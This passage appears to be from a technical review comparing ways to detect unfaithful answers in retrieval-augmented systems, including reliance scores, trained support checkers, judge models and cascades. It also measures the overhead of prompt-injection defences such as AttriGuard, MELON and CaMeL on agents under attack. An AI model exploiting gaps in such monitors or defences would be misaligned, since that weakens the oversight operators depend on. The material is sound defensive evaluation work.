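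Operators who run their own models can get around this, because AT2 needs only the attention weights from the answer back to the context and can recompute them from the hidden states. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed this on Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 still took less than half as long as one run of the model.

Customers of a closed model have far fewer options. He and colleagues note that proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 don't expose activations or attention. Kim and colleagues say the interfaces to such models typically can't score a given text either. Some interfaces return probabilities for the tokens the model has just written. Those are enough to measure uncertainty, but PMI and leave-one-out need the probability of the same answer under a different context. Customers can still change the input and compare the new output with the old, compute the scores on an open proxy model,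 or compare the output with its source.

### Measured overheads in agents

AttriGuard and MELON change the input and run the model again. He et al. measured the time and tokens this takes on AgentDojo tasks under attack. The times include calls to helper models, but the token counts cover only the agent.

| Defence | Time per task, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Time per task, Llama-3.3-70B | Input tokens, Gemini | Input tokens, Llama |
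|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | 14 s | 11,900 | 22,800 |
| MELON | 17 s | 29 s | 11,200 | 41,800 |
| AttriGuard | 32 s | 41 s | 12,800 | 45,400 |
| CaMeL | 165 s | 105 s | 126,600 | 89,700 |

AttriGuard nearly tripled the time for both agents and doubled the Llama agent's token use. It barely changed the Gemini agent's token use, because more of the attacks succeeded against the undefended Gemini agent, which used tokens to carry them out. Without attacks, AttriGuard would probably come closer to doubling Gemini's token use too.

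CausalArmor, which cleans text only after it flags a step, made Gemini 3 Pro take 1.38 times as long on DoomArena tasks without attacks. Kim and colleagues warn that the overhead can approach that of constant cleaning if it flags many steps.

### Checking the output against its source

The main alternative to a reliance score is a support checker, which checks whether the source supports the finished output. It needs only the text of both, so it works with closed models. It can also catch answers where the model relied on a passage but got its meaning wrong. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* mentions two existing checkers. Vectara's commercial detector gives each answer a single score, and LettuceDetect highlights the parts that look unsupported.

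*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, October 2026) compared several checkers on the 2,700 responses in RAGTruth's test set, 34.9% of which were unfaithful. The checkers included LettuceDetect, a small classifier trained on RAGTruth's human labels; MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model built to verify claims against documents; and Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary language model asked in a prompt whether any part of the response lacked support.

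Their own checker, the Grounding Probe, also uses an ordinary language model but doesn't prompt it for an answer. The model processes the context, question and response in one run. The probe then averages the model's hidden states at a middle layer over the response tokens, and a linear classifier turns the average into a probability that the response is unfaithful. They trained this classifier on 15,090 labelled responses. The table gives results for all the test responses together, with F1 at a threshold of 0.5.

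| Checker | AUROC | F1 | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, asked directly | 0.66 | 0.24 | Not comparable |
| MiniCheck | 0.66 | 0.58 | Not comparable |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 0.86 | 0.79 | 81 ms |
| Grounding Probe with a 3B model | 0.88 | 0.74 | 60 ms |
| Grounding Probe with a 14B model | 0.89 | 0.76 | 198 ms |
| Weighted average of LettuceDetect and the 14B probe | 0.92 | 0.82 | At least 198 ms |

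The same 3-billion-parameter model did much better when a classifier read its hidden states than when it had to give a verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues found a gap of at least 0.17 for all four models they tried. But they used a single untuned prompt, and one of the models scored below chance, so these results are weak evidence of how well a good judge can do. The wording of the question matters a lot. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a model called jev scored 0.79 on RAGTruth tasks with a generic question and 0.88 with one about faithfulness. The faithfulness question came from the judge used in that evaluation, which may account for part of the gain.

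The Grounding Probe cuts off inputs after 4,096 tokens, so it could not handle the 8,000-token example without changes. The longest RAGTruth test input uses only about two thirds of the 4,096-token limit, so the results don't cover longer contexts.

### Comparison with reliance scores

ReDeEP and LUMINA were tested on RAGTruth responses from the same models, so their AUROCs in the next table can be roughly compared. The first two columns come from the LUMINA paper, and the probe is the 14B version.

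| Responses from | ReDeEP | LUMINA | LettuceDetect | Grounding Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The checkers did better for all three models, but they had the advantage of learning from thousands of human labels in RAGTruth's training set, which includes responses from the same models. LUMINA uses no labels, and ReDeEP uses them only to choose its settings.

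The checkers' lead may also be smaller for stronger models. Rathmayr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for LUMINA on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the same two models, their probe averaged 0.82, LettuceDetect 0.75 and the combination of the two 0.87. These figures are uncertain because only about one in ten of the GPT responses was unfaithful, fewer than 50 per model. Yeh and colleagues had also run LUMINA on these models' responses by passing them through an open model, so LUMINA can be used without the generating model's weights, although Rathmayr and colleagues describe this as their method's advantage over it.

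The checkers look better again when each task is scored separately. On RAGTruth's summaries, the 14B probe reached 0.84 and LettuceDetect 0.75. In Kuleshova and colleagues' test, the reliance detectors DarkLens, ReDeEP and LUMINA scored between 0.54 and 0.66 on the news summaries. On questions, both checkers reached about 0.86, while the reliance detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.77. The checkers' figures combine responses from six models with very different error rates, which makes the responses easier to rank, but that probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

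A trained checker is therefore the better choice for finding unsupported answers if RAGTruth's labels are available and the operator's task resembles RAGTruth's. It is less clear how well a checker works on other data.

### Does the checker use the source?

A trained checker can learn shortcuts from its training data. Chundru and Biswas tested for this in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (September 2026). They trained a DeBERTa-v3 classifier on HaluEval, a benchmark whose unfaithful responses ChatGPT wrote on request, then gave the classifier only the question or prompt and the response, without the source.

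| Task | F1 with the source | F1 without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The classifier kept nearly all its accuracy on questions, so it can hardly have been comparing most answers with the source. Chundru and Biswas suggest that the false answers often contained implausible names or numbers. The classifier could also have learned to recognize how ChatGPT writes deliberately false answers, or it could itself have relied on its prior by using facts from its training.

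They conclude that the classifier uses the source overall, and the results on summaries support this. Half of HaluEval's responses are unfaithful, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67, and without the source the classifier did only slightly better than that on summaries. But on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims with evidence, the same classifier had an AUROC of 0.52 and labelled nearly all the claims unfaithful.

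Errors that models make by accident are much harder to detect than deliberate ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 human-labelled responses with contexts of up to 94,000 characters. A fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on sets with natural errors, including TRIVIA+. TRIVIA+ is probably harder than ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions on which a large model's answer had little overlap with the reference answer. Asking a language model to judge the responses was competitive with using the specialized detectors.

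RAGTruth's errors are also natural, so its results are more informative than HaluEval's, but the Grounding Probe could still have learned shortcuts from it. Rathmayr and colleagues ruled out one, the length of the response. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.66, but the probe's score fell only from 0.89 to 0.88 when they compared responses of similar length. They say they have not isolated other possible shortcuts. Without further training, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. Any operator who trains a checker could repeat the test with the source removed, which takes very little effort.

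### What a threshold does

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are unfaithful, and a detector catches 70% of them while wrongly flagging 25% of the faithful ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the detector flags 35 of the 50 unfaithful ones and about 238 of the 950 faithful ones, so only 35 of its 273 flags, or about 13%, are correct. A person who reviewed every flag would read roughly seven faithful outputs for each unfaithful one.

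This detector is not unusually bad. Its AUROC is about 0.80 if the scores of faithful and unfaithful outputs follow bell curves of equal width. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 70% of unfaithful outputs, it could wrongly flag only 3.7% of faithful ones, which would require an AUROC of about 0.95.

The Grounding Probe shows the same effect on real data. At the usual threshold, its F1 was 0.76 on the whole test set but 0.40 on the responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 10% of which were unfaithful. An operator whose model makes fewer errors than the models in RAGTruth needs to choose a new threshold.

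Detectors with the same accuracy can also make very different errors. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general model from OpenAI, on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. The three best judges, which included the decision models jev and pplx, all had a balanced accuracy of about 83%. The last column of the table applies their error rates to a system in which 5% of outputs are unfaithful.

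| Judge | Unfaithful responses missed | Faithful responses flagged | Cost per million responses | Time per response | Correct flags at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4,100 | 2.0 s | 15% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $83 | 0.28 s | 22% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | $34 | 0.34 s | 53% |

The best judge depends on what happens after a flag. If a person reviews every flag, pplx would waste much less of their time. If the software can cheaply rewrite a flagged answer, missing fewer errors matters more, and gpt-6-sol may be the better choice despite its price.

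RAGTruth's annotators missed some errors, so the false-alarm rates are probably too high for all three judges, perhaps most of all for gpt-6-sol, which flagged the most. But RAGTruth has been public for years, so any of these judges may have seen its responses in training, which could make the rates too low.

For the 8,000-token example, reading the context and answer would cost about 1.7 cents with gpt-6-sol at its list price and 0.017 cents with pplx. Neither judge needs access to the model that wrote the answer.

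### Combining a cheap score with a costlier check

Two detectors can do better together if they make different errors. Rathmayr and colleagues gave LettuceDetect's score a weight of 0.45 and the probe's score a weight of 0.55, which raised the AUROC from 0.86 for LettuceDetect alone to 0.92. Equal weights worked almost as well. Running both at once on separate graphics cards took about a third longer than running the slower detector alone, because the two programs competed for the machine's other resources.

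Sending only the uncertain cases to the probe raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 but lowered the best possible F1 by 0.03 to 0.04. Some responses then had a LettuceDetect score and others had a probe score, and no single threshold suited both.

Liu, Xue and colleagues had more success with a cascade, in which each judge passes the cases it is least confident about to the next judge. Because each judge gives its own verdict, the cascade doesn't need a common threshold. On RAGTruth, the best version used two decision models and reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol, at 1% to 3% of its cost. They chose the settings on the same responses they used for testing, but choosing them on separate responses lowered accuracy by at most half a point. They obtained the result by replaying stored verdicts, and they recommend testing cascades in live use.

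A cascade depends on judges' confidence scores to identify likely errors, and these scores predict errors only moderately well. Across the five kinds of error in the study, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of at least 90% for 69% of its mistakes. A cascade that started with gpt-6-sol and passed on only its uncertain cases would leave most of its mistakes in place.

A reliance score could serve as the first stage, with a support checker for the outputs it flags. The results below are for 1,000 outputs, using the detector that catches 70% of unfaithful outputs with 25% false alarms, followed by a checker with pplx's error rates. They assume that the two make errors independently.

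| Monitor | Outputs the checker reads | Unfaithful outputs caught, of 50 | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance score alone | 0 | 35 | 238 | 13% |
| Checker alone | 1,000 | 34 | 30 | 53% |
| Reliance score, then checker | 273 | 24 | 8 | 76% |

The combination avoids nearly three quarters of the checks and most of the false alarms, but it catches fewer than half of the unfaithful outputs. The checker doesn't run on outputs that the first stage passes, and many of the unfaithful ones among them could be misreadings of the source passage, which a checker is well suited to catch. Lowering the first stage's threshold would catch more of these, but for a score with an AUROC of 0.80, flagging 95% of unfaithful outputs means also flagging about two thirds of the faithful ones, so the checker would still have to process nearly 70% of all outputs.

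A two-stage check is worthwhile only if the first stage costs much less than the second. A hidden-state projection used before gpt-6-sol meets that condition for an operator who runs an open model. Running the model again with replaced documents probably doesn't, since it doubles the work for every answer to avoid some of the checks. With a judge as cheap as pplx, the operator can check every answer and average in the reliance score if that improves accuracy on their own labelled examples.
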